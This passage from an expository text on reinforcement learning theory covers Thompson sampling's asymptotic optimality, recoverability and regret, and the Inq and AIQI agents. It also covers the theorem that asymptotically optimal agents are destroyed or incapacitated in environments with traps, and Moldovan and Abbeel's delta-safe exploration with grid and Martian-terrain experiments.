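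In the example of the habit and the feared hell, this agent has a 5% chance of drawing the favourable world each time, so it leaves the habit after about 20 draws on average. It then learns whether the hell exists, but if it does, the agent is already in it.

The theorem states that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. For every environment μ in the class,

E[V\*(h) − V^π(h)] → 0 as t → ∞,

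where π is the Thompson sampling policy, h is the history up to step t, and μ generates the observations and rewards. The proof has four main steps.

1. **The posterior settles down.** With probability 1, the weight of each candidate converges, and the weight of the true environment does not converge to zero. After some step, almost all the weight therefore lies on a finite set of candidates whose weights barely change.
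2. **Predictions about the agent's own future converge.** By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, a Bayesian mixture that includes the truth eventually predicts the consequences of the policy the agent actually follows. Most of the posterior weight is then on candidates that agree with the true environment about what will happen under Thompson sampling.
3. **The agreement extends to the optimal policies.** Let w be the smallest weight that any candidate in the finite set ever has. Thompson sampling draws any given candidate twice in a row with probability at least w², and two draws are enough to cover a full horizon from any step. So if two environments differed by an amount d about the results of that candidate's optimal policy, they would differ by at least w²d about the results of Thompson sampling. The second difference becomes negligible, so the first does too.
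4. **The sampled policy is nearly optimal.** The true environment μ and the sample ρ now assign almost the same value to μ's optimal policy, and almost the same value to ρ's. In ρ, the policy that is best for ρ does at least as well as the policy that is best for μ. It must therefore do almost as well in μ.

With w = 0.1, for example, a disagreement of 0.5 about some candidate's optimal policy would produce a disagreement of at least 0.005 about the agent's own future. The agent may remain uncertain about the true environment forever, but only among candidates whose differences don't affect its performance.

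Every comparison in the proof starts from the agent's actual history, never from another position it could have reached. The proof therefore doesn't need the route from poorer states to richer ones that the UCRL2 proof used to limit how much their values could differ. In Heaven or Hell, with equal weight on the two worlds, Thompson sampling picks the wrong first action half the time. Its gap is zero from the second step on, so the theorem holds even though the expected regret is T/2.

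The proof assumes that the true environment is on the list of candidates and has a positive prior weight. It divides by such weights, so it doesn't extend to uncountable classes, such as coins whose probability of heads can be any real number from 0 to 1. It also gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are unlikely for classes as large as the one it covers.

Thompson sampling can do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent in the short run. Leike and colleagues describe a set of n possible worlds with n + 1 levers. In each world, lever 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. When ε is small enough, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls lever 1 and loses εn over n steps, while Thompson sampling searches for the lever that gives 1 and loses about n/2. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the losses are 1 and about 500.

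Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal either. Leike and colleagues prove this with an environment where a detour takes two steps and earns no reward, but might begin to yield reward at any later time. The agent keeps sampling worlds where the detour has begun to yield reward, so it tries the detour infinitely often. After the first step, the best choice is to turn back, but the agent continues because it is committed to the world it sampled. Its value is then at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the best, or 0.045 for γ = 0.9. These moments become rarer but never stop occurring, so the gap doesn't converge to zero with probability 1.

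### How recoverability turns optimality into low regret

An environment satisfies the *recoverability* assumption of Leike and colleagues if

sup over π of | E under π\* of V\*(h) − E under π of V\*(h) | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here π\* is the optimal policy, and h is the history up to step t. The first term is the average value available at step t to an agent that has behaved optimally from the start. The second is the value available to an agent that has followed some other policy π and switches to the optimal one at step t. The supremum is the largest difference over all policies π. In Heaven or Hell, the first term is 1 and the second can be 0 at every later step, so the condition fails.

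Leike and colleagues prove that an agent has regret o(T) if it is asymptotically optimal in mean and the environment is recoverable. The discount weights must also be positive and never increase, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. The proof compares the agent with any rival policy:

1. Recoverability implies that, at late steps, the positions the agent has reached offer almost the same best value, on average, as those the rival has reached.
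2. Asymptotic optimality implies that the agent obtains almost all the value its own positions offer.
3. The rival cannot obtain more than its positions offer, so from late steps onward its discounted future reward is at most slightly higher than the agent's.
4. A lemma converts this into a bound on total undiscounted reward. If the rival's discounted advantage stays below ε from step t₀ onward, its total advantage after T steps is at most t₀ + ε(T − t₀ + 1) + H·(1 + ε)/(1 − ε), where H is the effective horizon at step T.

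Only the first step uses recoverability. The fourth step needs the condition on the horizon, because the last term must be small compared with T. If the horizon grew in proportion to T, the agent could repeatedly explore for a fixed share of it and lose a fixed share of all the reward so far. A zero weight would also be a problem, because the agent would not care what it earned at that step.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment perfectly can have linear regret. Suppose it can either earn 1 per step for ten steps and then nothing forever, or earn 0.6 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the first option has a normalized discounted value of 0.65 and the second 0.6, so the optimal policy takes the first. After a million steps, the agent has earned 10 units instead of 600,000. It chose correctly by its own standard, but it discounted the future so heavily that it accepted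 a loss it could never recover from.

### Why discounting affects recoverability

Recoverability depends on both the environment and how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step at its workbench and nothing elsewhere. It can get back from the farthest corner of the building in five steps, so it can undo any mistake within five steps.

Suppose the robot counts the next ten steps equally and ignores everything after them. A robot in the far corner will miss five of the ten rewards, half of the available value. This loss is the same at step 100 and at step one million, but the condition requires it to shrink to zero, so the environment is not recoverable. If the window instead grows to 100 steps and then to 1,000, the loss falls to 5% and then 0.5%.

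The same calculation for four standard discount functions gives the share of value that a robot in the far corner has lost:

| Weight of step k | Loss at step 100 | Loss at step 10,000 | Loss at step 1,000,000 | Recoverable | Horizon grows more slowly than t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵏ | 41% | 41% | 41% | No | Yes (constant) |
| 0.99ᵏ | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | No | Yes (constant) |
| e^(−√k)/√k | 22% | 2.5% | 0.25% | Yes | Yes |
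| 1/(k(k+1)) | 4.8% | 0.05% | 0.0005% | Yes | No |

Only the third function, which is the example Leike and colleagues give, satisfies both conditions of the regret theorem. They note that with any growing horizon, every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable, so the theorem covers many environments with hidden states. Under geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, weakly communicating POMDPs are in general not recoverable. Some environments still are, such as a pair of levers whose payoffs never change, because the agent's actions there don't affect what it can earn later.

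When the condition fails, regret can keep growing even if the robot knows the building and can reach every part of it. Suppose its workbench gives a reward of 0.5 per step and a second bench, five steps away, gives 1. With γ = 0.8, moving is worth only 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, compared with 0.5 for staying, so the optimal policy is to stay, and regret grows by about 0.5 at every step. With the discount function in the third row, the robot leaves for the second bench before step 20.

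A communicating environment is therefore not enough to give a discounting agent low regret in undiscounted reward. The agent must also be patient enough to find the return journey, or the move to a better place, worthwhile. UCRL2 avoids this problem because it maximizes long-run average reward, which a journey of any finite length does not reduce.

### Exploring in proportion to what there is to learn

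Leike and colleagues left open whether any policy could be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that one can if the agent has a *bounded* horizon. A horizon is bounded if, for any ε > 0, some fixed number of future steps always carries all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight, as is the case with geometric discounting.

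The agent Inq (short for "inquisitive reinforcement learner") normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but it sometimes explores by following an *expedition*. For each number of steps m, the expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain, meaning how far the agent expects its posterior to move. At each step, the agent follows the m-step expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m+1)) and a constant times the expected information gain. For a three-step expedition, this probability is at most 1 in 36. The agent must choose the expedition afresh at each of the three steps to complete it, so the probability of completing it is at most 1 in 46,656.

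The proof by Cohen and colleagues relies on a prior with finite entropy, which limits the total information the agent can expect to gain to a finite amount. If an expedition kept offering a substantial expected gain, the agent would repeat it until the gains exceeded this total. The expected gain from every expedition therefore falls to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. Even the most informative plan of any given length would then provide no new information, so the agent can predict the results of every plan of that length. This makes the Bayes-optimal action nearly optimal in the true environment.

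Inq avoids the problem that keeps Thompson sampling from strong optimality by never committing to finish an expedition. Even halfway through one, it will most likely return to the best action it knows, so its expected reward stays close to optimal. The drawback is that long expeditions are extremely rare.

The bounded horizon matters because the agent learns to predict any *fixed* number of steps ahead. If its horizon keeps growing, it may never learn to predict that far. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

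Inq's theorem requires a bounded horizon, but weakly communicating POMDPs are guaranteed to be recoverable only if the horizon grows. Inq therefore has low regret in environments that are recoverable under geometric discounting, but its theorem doesn't guarantee low regret in the building with the five-step journey. Thompson sampling achieves optimality in mean, a weaker property, with any horizon, so it can use a growing one and meet the conditions for both optimality and recoverability.

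Cohen and colleagues also compared simplified versions of the agents in simulated grids with one reward dispenser, averaging over 50 runs. Inq performed about as well as Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid and better on a 20 × 20 grid. On both grids, it performed about as well as BayesExp, which *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) describes as a Bayes-optimal agent that explores in bursts when it expects to learn enough. The agents could plan only six steps ahead, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling did worse on the large grid because it acted randomly whenever its sampled dispenser was out of range. The results therefore show how well these agents search a grid with a short planning horizon, which the theorems do not address. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, although Leike and colleagues had proved only that it is optimal in mean and left open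 whether it is weakly optimal.

### Universal agents without a world model

Recent work extends these results to other kinds of agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point that AIXI can fail under a bad prior and that added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, alleviates the problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalizes AIXI from rewards to other utility functions, and requires a form of continuity to ensure an optimal policy exists.

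*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves optimality for an agent that has no model of its environment. The agent, AIQI, uses the history to directly predict its own future reward after each possible action. It takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability τ it acts at random. AIQI is *strongly asymptotically ε-optimal*, which means that, for any positive ε chosen in advance, its gap from the optimal value eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. Lattimore and Hutter's argument about "up" and "down" shows that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, achieves this for any ε below 1/4.

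The proof starts from the gap between the agent's value and the value of making the best choice now and then following its usual policy. This one-step gap becomes small as the predictions improve. Kim and Lee then show that the agent's full gap from the optimal value is at most the discounted sum of the one-step gaps along a hypothetical better path of L steps, plus γᴸ for all later steps. As in the Thompson sampling proof, the comparison starts from the agent's current position, and the environment need not be recoverable.

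The theorem requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that the agent's set of possible predictors must include the correct one. This is harder to ensure for AIQI than for Thompson sampling, because the rewards AIQI predicts depend on its policy, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee use a known solution based on *reflective oracles*, idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. They also repair an earlier optimality proof for Self-AIXI, an agent that models both its environment and itself. They replace assumptions that the proof's critics considered unjustified with a small rate of random exploration.

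AIQI never stops exploring. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows τ of at most 0.00005, or one random choice in 20,000 steps. Suppose one of two actions always leads to a trap and the other gives a reward of 1. At this rate, random choices alone take the agent into the trap after about 40,000 steps on average. The theorem still holds, because the risk lowers the agent's value by only about 0.0025 before it enters the trap, and its gap from the optimal value is zero afterwards. Cohen and colleagues had already proved in 2020 that asymptotically optimal agents in general face this danger.

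## Why asymptotically optimal agents are destroyed or incapacitated

Asymptotic optimality itself exposes AIQI to traps, so a cleverer way of exploring would not protect it. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that, under one condition on the true environment, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent makes any given event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or left with no way to destroy itself, a state Cohen and colleagues call *incapacitated*.

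The condition is the *No Heaven Assumption*. It states that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, the highest value possible:

lim sup V^π(h) < 1 with probability 1.

The lim sup is the highest level that the value keeps approaching as time goes on. An environment that gives a reward of 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth satisfies the assumption, since the value stays near 0.9 when γ = 0.99. An environment with longer and longer runs of maximal reward violates it, even if long unrewarded stretches separate the runs. With γ = 0.99, the value at the start of a 459-step run is above 0.99.

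### Contexts, events and access

Imagine a robot that works on a pier with a weak railing. When the robot drives into the railing for three steps, it has a 1% chance of breaking through and falling into the sea.

A *context* is a set of finite histories, such as all those that end with the robot at the railing. The context occurs whenever the history so far belongs to the set. An *event* is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the robot ever falls into the sea. The event happens if the complete history belongs to the set.

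An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a plan, a context, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that:

- the context occurs infinitely often, and
- each time it occurs, following the plan for k steps would make the event happen with a probability above ε.

A computer must be able to follow the plan and recognize the context. In the pier example, the plan is "drive forward", the context is "at the railing", k is 3, and ε can be any number below 1%. If no such combination exists, the event *becomes inaccessible*.

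Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined, because the theorem holds for any event. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. They also suggest a definition for sceptics, in which the agent counts as destroyed if the sceptic would very probably agree that it was after reading its history at a computer terminal. The sceptic's brain determines a probability for each answer they might type, so this definition is precise in principle, though nobody could compute it.

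### The Try Everything lemma

The theorem follows from a lemma about how much the agent has to explore. The lemma applies to any computable deterministic plan π, any recognizable context C that occurs infinitely often, and any number of steps m. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows π for m steps in a row, starting from C, infinitely often.

The proof compares the true environment μ with an imagined one:

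1. For any number n, let ν be an environment that copies μ until the agent has followed π for m steps from C a total of n times. After that, ν pays a reward of 1 at every step forever. A computer could calculate the probabilities of ν, so the agent's guarantee of optimality covers ν as well as μ.
2. Say that the agent is *one step short* when the next step of π would complete the nth run. In ν, taking that step is worth 1, the highest possible value.
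3. Suppose that the agent is one step short infinitely often. Then it never takes the step, because after the nth run it could never again be one step short of it. Nothing it experiences therefore distinguishes ν from μ.
4. By the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's value in μ eventually stays below 1 by some margin. The same is true in ν, because the agent never collects the extra reward. (If the agent randomizes, the chance that it will still take the step shrinks to zero along such a history.) In ν, the agent therefore falls short of the optimal value by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, which contradicts strong optimality. So the agent is one step short only finitely often.
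5. Now suppose that the agent completes only n − 1 runs in its whole life. If m = 1, every later occurrence of C leaves it one step short of the nth run. C occurs infinitely often, which contradicts step 4, so the lemma holds for plans of one step. If m = 2, the agent takes the first step of the plan infinitely often by the result for m = 1, and each time this leaves it one step short. The same contradiction follows, and the argument extends to m = 3 and upwards.

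However many times the robot has hit the railing, there is a computable world in which the next hit brings maximal reward forever. Asymptotic optimality requires the robot to perform well in every computable world, even those it considers absurdly improbable. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, but he didn't, though it bothered him that he might be missing out forever.

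### From trying everything to destruction

If destruction becomes inaccessible, the theorem already holds. Otherwise, by the lemma, the agent follows the destructive plan infinitely often, and infinitely many of these runs do not overlap. Each of these destroys the agent with probability at least ε, so the probability of surviving N of them is at most (1 − ε)^N, which goes to zero as N grows. If each attempt on the pier has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 0.004%.

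The theorem doesn't give a time by which this happens. The attempts could be so far apart that the agent survives for longer than anyone would use it, and no real machine runs for infinitely many steps. But in simple cases, even rare exploration can destroy an agent quickly. Suppose one of two actions is fatal. At step t, the agent chooses between them at random with probability 1/t, and otherwise takes the safe one. About 1 in 1,800 such agents survives the first million steps.

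The same theorem applies to good events, such as the robot inventing a better railing, and to events that rule each other out. If a sculptor's robot can either sell a unique statue or melt it down, whichever happens first makes the other inaccessible.

For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues state a weaker result: the event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. A context occurs regularly if it takes up a positive share of the agent's time in the long run. A robot that is at the railing on every tenth step is there regularly, but one that is there only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not. The second robot can pass up the opportunity every time and still be weakly optimal, because the lost value averages out to zero over time.

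The published proof of this version has a gap. It shows that the agent cannot be one step short for a positive share of the time, then concludes that the agent is one step short only finitely often. This doesn't follow, because the agent could be one step short infinitely often while the share of time it spends that way falls to zero. The proof still works for one-step plans, but longer plans appear to allow a counterexample.

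Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, "up" gives a reward of 0.95, "down" gives 0, and two downs in a row destroy the agent. At step t, the agent goes down with probability 1/t, and after every down it goes straight back up. If the rewards ever deviate from this pattern, it switches to a method known to be weakly optimal. If a second down in a row instead led to a reward of 1 forever, going down twice would be worth 0.9 at the outset, compared with 0.95 for staying up. The agent therefore gives up value only right after a down, and these moments take up a shrinking share of its time. It is weakly optimal, yet it can avoid destruction forever while never being more than two steps away from it.

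A strongly optimal agent can't do this, because the moments just after a down recur infinitely often and the agent must eventually be near-optimal at all of them.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

The theorem does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small Bayesian agent that has a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. Action 0 always yields a reward of 0.5. Action 1 yields 0 until some unknown step i, and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never yielding a reward of 1, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, …. The probability that action 1 yields 1 from the beginning is therefore 1/4.

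Always choosing action 0 is worth 0.5. Trying action 1 once at step 0, and keeping to it only if it pays, is worth

1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · (0.9 · 0.5) = 0.5875.

The second term is the value of getting nothing on the first step and 0.5 on every later one. Since 0.5875 is more than 0.5, never exploring can't be the best policy.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103. Even if another attempt were certain to succeed in all the remaining worlds, it would be worth at most

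102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries action 1 again. By the same calculation, a failed attempt at step 8 would already be enough to stop it.

The risk of death can also stop a Bayesian agent from exploring, as the possibility of hell did. Suppose that action 1 might end all reward. If it doesn't, trying it is worth at most 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0.45 = 0.725, because half of the prior weight is on worlds where it never gives reward. When the probability that it is fatal exceeds 31%, trying it is worth less than 0.5 at every step, so the Bayesian agent never does. A strongly optimal agent would eventually try action 1 even if it put that probability at 99%.

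Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when it judges the risk too high. AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal therefore looks less like a defect in an environment that can destroy the agent.

### What the theorem depends on

The lemma uses only a small part of the class of computable environments. In the pier example, that part consists of the true environment and the copies of it in which the railing eventually leads to heaven. An agent that excludes those copies from the start can stop driving into the railing.

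Restricting the class to finite MDPs excludes many of them, because an action's effects in a given state can't depend on how often the agent has tried it. The agent can then stop after enough attempts. But one attempt may be fatal, as the lever was for UCRL2, so the agent would need to know in advance that the plan isn't worth trying even once.

Cohen and colleagues chose the larger class of environments because they want their conclusions to apply to advanced agents in the real world, which is not a finite MDP with an observable state. They argue that if their result held only for finite MDPs, one could hope that the problem would fade as AI improves, just as car crashes might become rarer as self-driving systems get better.

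Cohen presented the result on the forum LessWrong in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*. A reader questioned the choice of environment class, noting that it includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, and that a person who knows they won't change can do well without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the true environment and that one could follow it. He added that people are only "pretty sure" that physics won't change, and that they face the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction under more realistic kinds of uncertainty.

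The reader is right that nobody needs to test every computable hypothesis about a railing. Cohen's reply is stronger where experts disagree, for instance about whether a new technology is safe. But even then, an agent can weigh the probabilities and choose not to experiment, as the Bayesian agent does. The theorem rules this out only for agents that must become optimal in every world they consider.

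The No Heaven Assumption requires that some possible world is always better than the real one. An agent that already receives nearly maximal reward forever can stop exploring without losing anything, because nothing undiscovered can improve on it. The assumption is easy to satisfy. For example, it holds if the reward signal can go up to 1 but the true environment never gives more than 0.9. Designers could instead guarantee the agent maximal reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues point out that this would basically amount to freezing its policy. They also say that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

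The proof also works for an agent whose value may stay as much as ε below the optimal value, provided its own value stays more than ε below 1. With ε = 0.05, an agent that earns 0.9 per step must still try everything, because a heaven would raise its value by 0.1, but an agent that earns 0.96 can stop exploring, because it could gain at most 0.04.

Cohen and colleagues argue that if destruction is "inaccessible" to an advanced agent, the agent has lost a great deal of its ability. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital whose carers have taken away even pens, in case the patient uses them for self-harm. They accept that this doesn't hold for a chess program, which can't destroy itself but has lost no ability.

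An advanced agent may be thriving and still meet the formal definition of incapacitated. The definition treats an event as accessible only if the agent can cause it within a fixed number of steps and with at least a fixed probability. If a robot builds a higher railing every year, so that falling into the sea takes ten steps, then a hundred, then a thousand, the fall becomes inaccessible. Destruction becomes inaccessible to a robot that keeps improving its armour until the chance of destruction per attempt approaches zero, so both robots would count as incapacitated.

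Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with defining destruction narrowly: the agent could lose access to that kind of destruction without being incapacitated. An agent might also arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine, and some theories of personal identity would then deny that it had been destroyed. The theorem therefore proves that no recognizable danger of a fixed size can remain accessible to the agent forever. Being destroyed or incapacitated is the most obvious way for the agent to lose that access, but the theorem doesn't prove that this happens.

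### How much this matters outside the theory

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues warn that the ergodicity assumption "may have led us entirely astray" in preparing agents to explore dangerous environments. They compare it with the common assumption that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm designed for that kind of noise often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one designed for an environment without traps may fail catastrophically in an environment that has them, because its designers assumed that catastrophic failure couldn't happen. Cohen and colleagues are milder in their conclusion, where they cast doubt on how widely results based on ergodicity apply but grant that the assumption has produced useful designs for some settings.

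They also argue that their theorem adds to the familiar point that low-regret algorithms fall into traps. Asymptotic optimality only requires the agent to do as well as it can from wherever it is, yet an agent that meets even this standard is destroyed or incapacitated. They call the standard "much weaker" than low regret. It is weaker in what it compares the agent against, but low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality.

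Simplifying assumptions can still be a reasonable place to start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2019 announcement *New paper* presents a regret bound by Vanessa Kosoy that allows traps because the agent can occasionally let a mentor choose its action. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy defends making as many simplifying assumptions as necessary, provided some of the core difficulty remains, and then relaxing them one by one. This test counts against assuming ergodicity when studying safe exploration, because little of the difficulty remains without irreversible mistakes, but the assumption easily passes when studying how fast an agent can learn.

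The theorem's practical importance also depends on how common traps are. Most actions that look reasonable to a person have no important irreversible effects. Physical laws are the same everywhere, and most effects of an action stay local and fade, so small experiments can be informative without much risk. Evolution is a kind of trial-and-error learning, and in billions of years no gene has destroyed all life on Earth. Perhaps traps are so rare that a learner with a weaker guarantee would seldom meet one.

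Evolution has left some life on Earth, but most species have died out, so it is not a good model of safety for any particular species. It also provides little evidence about dangers that arise only with advanced technology. Nuclear war, for example, is too destructive for people to learn to prevent it by trial and error. An agent that uses Thompson sampling and gives 5% probability to a world where nuclear war is beneficial would plan for that world in 5% of its draws. A designer could make the agent discard improbable worlds before it draws, but the agent would then lose its guarantee of optimality in those worlds.

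A more precise version of the optimistic view is that an agent can explore the world in stages. A cautious learner that rarely falls into traps explores first. A more powerful learner then uses those observations to avoid traps that the first couldn't reach, and each later stage does the same. If the first learner falls into a trap at most once in a million steps and runs for 10,000 steps, its total risk is at most 1%. Ten stages with the same risk add up to about 10%, so a long series is safe only if the risk per stage keeps shrinking. This describes a class of environments in which safe learning is possible, but doesn't establish that the real world is one of them. A new technology may be dangerous in ways unlike anything seen at earlier stages.

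Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic in the respects that matter: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." The child should learn enough to recognize later which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need a theory of parenting too, and also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

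In a comment on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal*, Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replied that the simplest version of parenting already involves a Bayes-optimal agent. Such an agent balances learning against safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to strike the right balance. How much it explores depends entirely on its prior. Parents can guide the agent to places where the trade-off is less severe.

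Another commenter asked what weaker guarantee could replace asymptotic optimality without returning to maximizing expected reward under a prior. Cohen's only good answer was the guarantee of matching a mentor. The commenter considered comparing the agent with the best member of some class of algorithms, but found that the obvious classes all include an algorithm that picks the right answer by luck. In Heaven or Hell, for example, "always choose action 1" is a very simple policy, but in one of the two worlds no learner can be sure of matching it.

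Rohin Shah, in a draft review for his Alignment Newsletter, agreed that an agent can't avoid every violation of a safety constraint unless a mentor already knows how to, but he thought some exploration can be safe. Once an agent has a good model of the world, it can look for areas where it is uncertain about the outcome but confident that no permanent harm will follow. His example is trying a new food when he doesn't know whether he will like it but is quite sure it won't kill him.

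An agent that explores only in this way avoids anything it can't be confident about, so it isn't asymptotically optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its safety depends on whether its confidence is justified. Shah knows that restaurant food is safe because many other people have eaten it, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to infer which new places it could come back from based on the places it has already visited.

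## Exploring only where a way back exists

Moldovan and Abbeel base a safety rule on this kind of inference. The agent may explore only with policies that leave it a good enough chance of returning to its starting state, and they don't assume that the environment is communicating. They compare this to a novice learning to fly a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down again, and, until the controls are familiar, stays low enough to land safely by switching it off.

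### Delta-safe policies

The agent starts in a home state s₀. It has a belief β, which gives a probability to each MDP that it might be in. It explores with an outbound policy π_o until a random recall time T, when it switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy π_r for which

E_β [ P(the agent reaches s₀ | π_o until time T, then π_r) ] ≥ δ.

The probability inside the brackets is for one possible MDP, and E_β averages it over the belief. For the helicopter, δ = 0.98 means a 98% chance of landing safely whenever the operator ends the flight. This chance is calculated from the agent's belief, so it is only as accurate as that belief. Moldovan and Abbeel do not require certainty, because almost any real system has a small chance of breaking due to bad luck.

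The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, or after about 100 steps on average if γ = 0.99. Suppose an agent thinks an untried lever has a 50% chance of leading to a trap, and that it could return otherwise. If it pulls the lever at once, its chance of getting home is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, where 0.01 is the chance the recall comes first. At a safety level of 0.9, the agent leaves the lever alone, whereas UCRL2 eventually pulled it.

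The rule also excludes good one-way moves. Even if the agent knew that pulling the lever would earn it a reward of 1 per step forever, pulling it would not be δ-safe, because the agent could never return home.

### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to each of three definitions that look more natural.

Listing the safe states and actions and forbidding the rest does not always work, because whether an action is safe can depend on how often the agent takes it. Suppose a jump has a 1% chance of breaking a robot. With γ = 0.99, a robot that jumps once has at least a 99% chance of getting home, and one that jumps at every step has about a 50% chance. At a safety level of 0.8, only the robot that jumps once is safe, but no list of safe actions can separate the two because both use the same action in the same state.

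The δ-safe formula requires a single return policy for all the possible worlds. A weaker definition would require only that a way back exists in each world. Suppose a corridor has two doors, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the agent gives each arrangement a probability of 1/2. A way home exists in both worlds, so entering the corridor is 100% safe by the weaker definition. But the agent does not know which door to take. Any return policy works half the time, so the chance of getting home is again 0.505, as the δ-safe formula correctly gives. If the wrong door were locked instead of leading into a pit, the agent could try both, and the corridor would be safe.

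The third definition replaces the agent's belief over possible worlds with a single average world. Suppose a room has one door, which always opens in half of the possible worlds and never opens in the other half. In the average world, each attempt to open the door has a 50% chance of success, independent of earlier attempts, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually. In reality, every attempt has the same outcome, so the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever.

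### A bound that the agent can compute

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The proof uses 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". They turn the list into a maze where, to get home, the agent must pass through one of three rooms for each condition. Each room is labelled with one of the condition's terms, such as "A" or "not C", and the door out opens only if that label is true. The agent doesn't know which labels are true. A route home has some chance of working only if it never relies on both "A" and "not A", and such a route exists exactly when the conditions can all hold at once.

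Their algorithm therefore uses a lower bound on the probability of getting home. It plans with the average dynamics but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is unsure what an action does:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E_β [ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ],

where P is the transition probability in one possible world and p is its average over the belief. If the agent knows exactly where an action leads, the penalty is zero.

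For the door that always or never opens, the probability of getting out is 1 or 0, with an average of 1/2. This probability falls short of the average by 1/2 in half of the worlds, which contributes −1/4. The probability of staying in the room contributes another −1/4, so σ = −1/2. If v is the bound on the agent's chance of getting home from the room, then v = −1/2 + 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · v, which gives v = 0. The true chance is 1/2, so the bound is safe but pessimistic, while the average dynamics without a penalty gave 1. Moldovan and Abbeel found that the penalty in their grid experiments was twice as large as necessary, and here too, halving the penalty would give the true chance of exactly 1/2.

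The agent plans in two steps:

1. It finds the return policy with the best penalized value. This gives v(s), a lower bound on its chance of getting home from each state s.
2. It finds the outbound policy with the highest reward, including a bonus for exploring, subject to the constraint that the expected sum of γᵗ · [(1 − γ) · v(S_t) + γ · σ(S_t, A_t)] is at least δ.

Both steps are linear programs, which computers solve efficiently. The agent then takes one action, updates its belief and plans again. The bonus can come from most existing exploration methods, so the constraint can make those methods safe without replacing them. But a pessimistic bound rejects some δ-safe policies.

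### Results on grids and on Martian terrain

In the grid experiments, each square has an unknown height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. In one grid, moving east carried a 20% risk, because one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would leave the agent unable to return. The agent did not move east with δ = 1 but did with a lower δ, even though its bound overestimated the risk as 40%.

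In randomly generated grids, the safety constraint *increased* the share of squares the agent explored. Agents without it got stuck early and saw little of the map.

The Martian test used satellite data for an area of 2 km by 1 km, divided into 20-metre squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter craters that it couldn't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) fell over 15,000 steps:

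| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the average dynamics without the penalty did as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. Guaranteed safety was impossible on this terrain.

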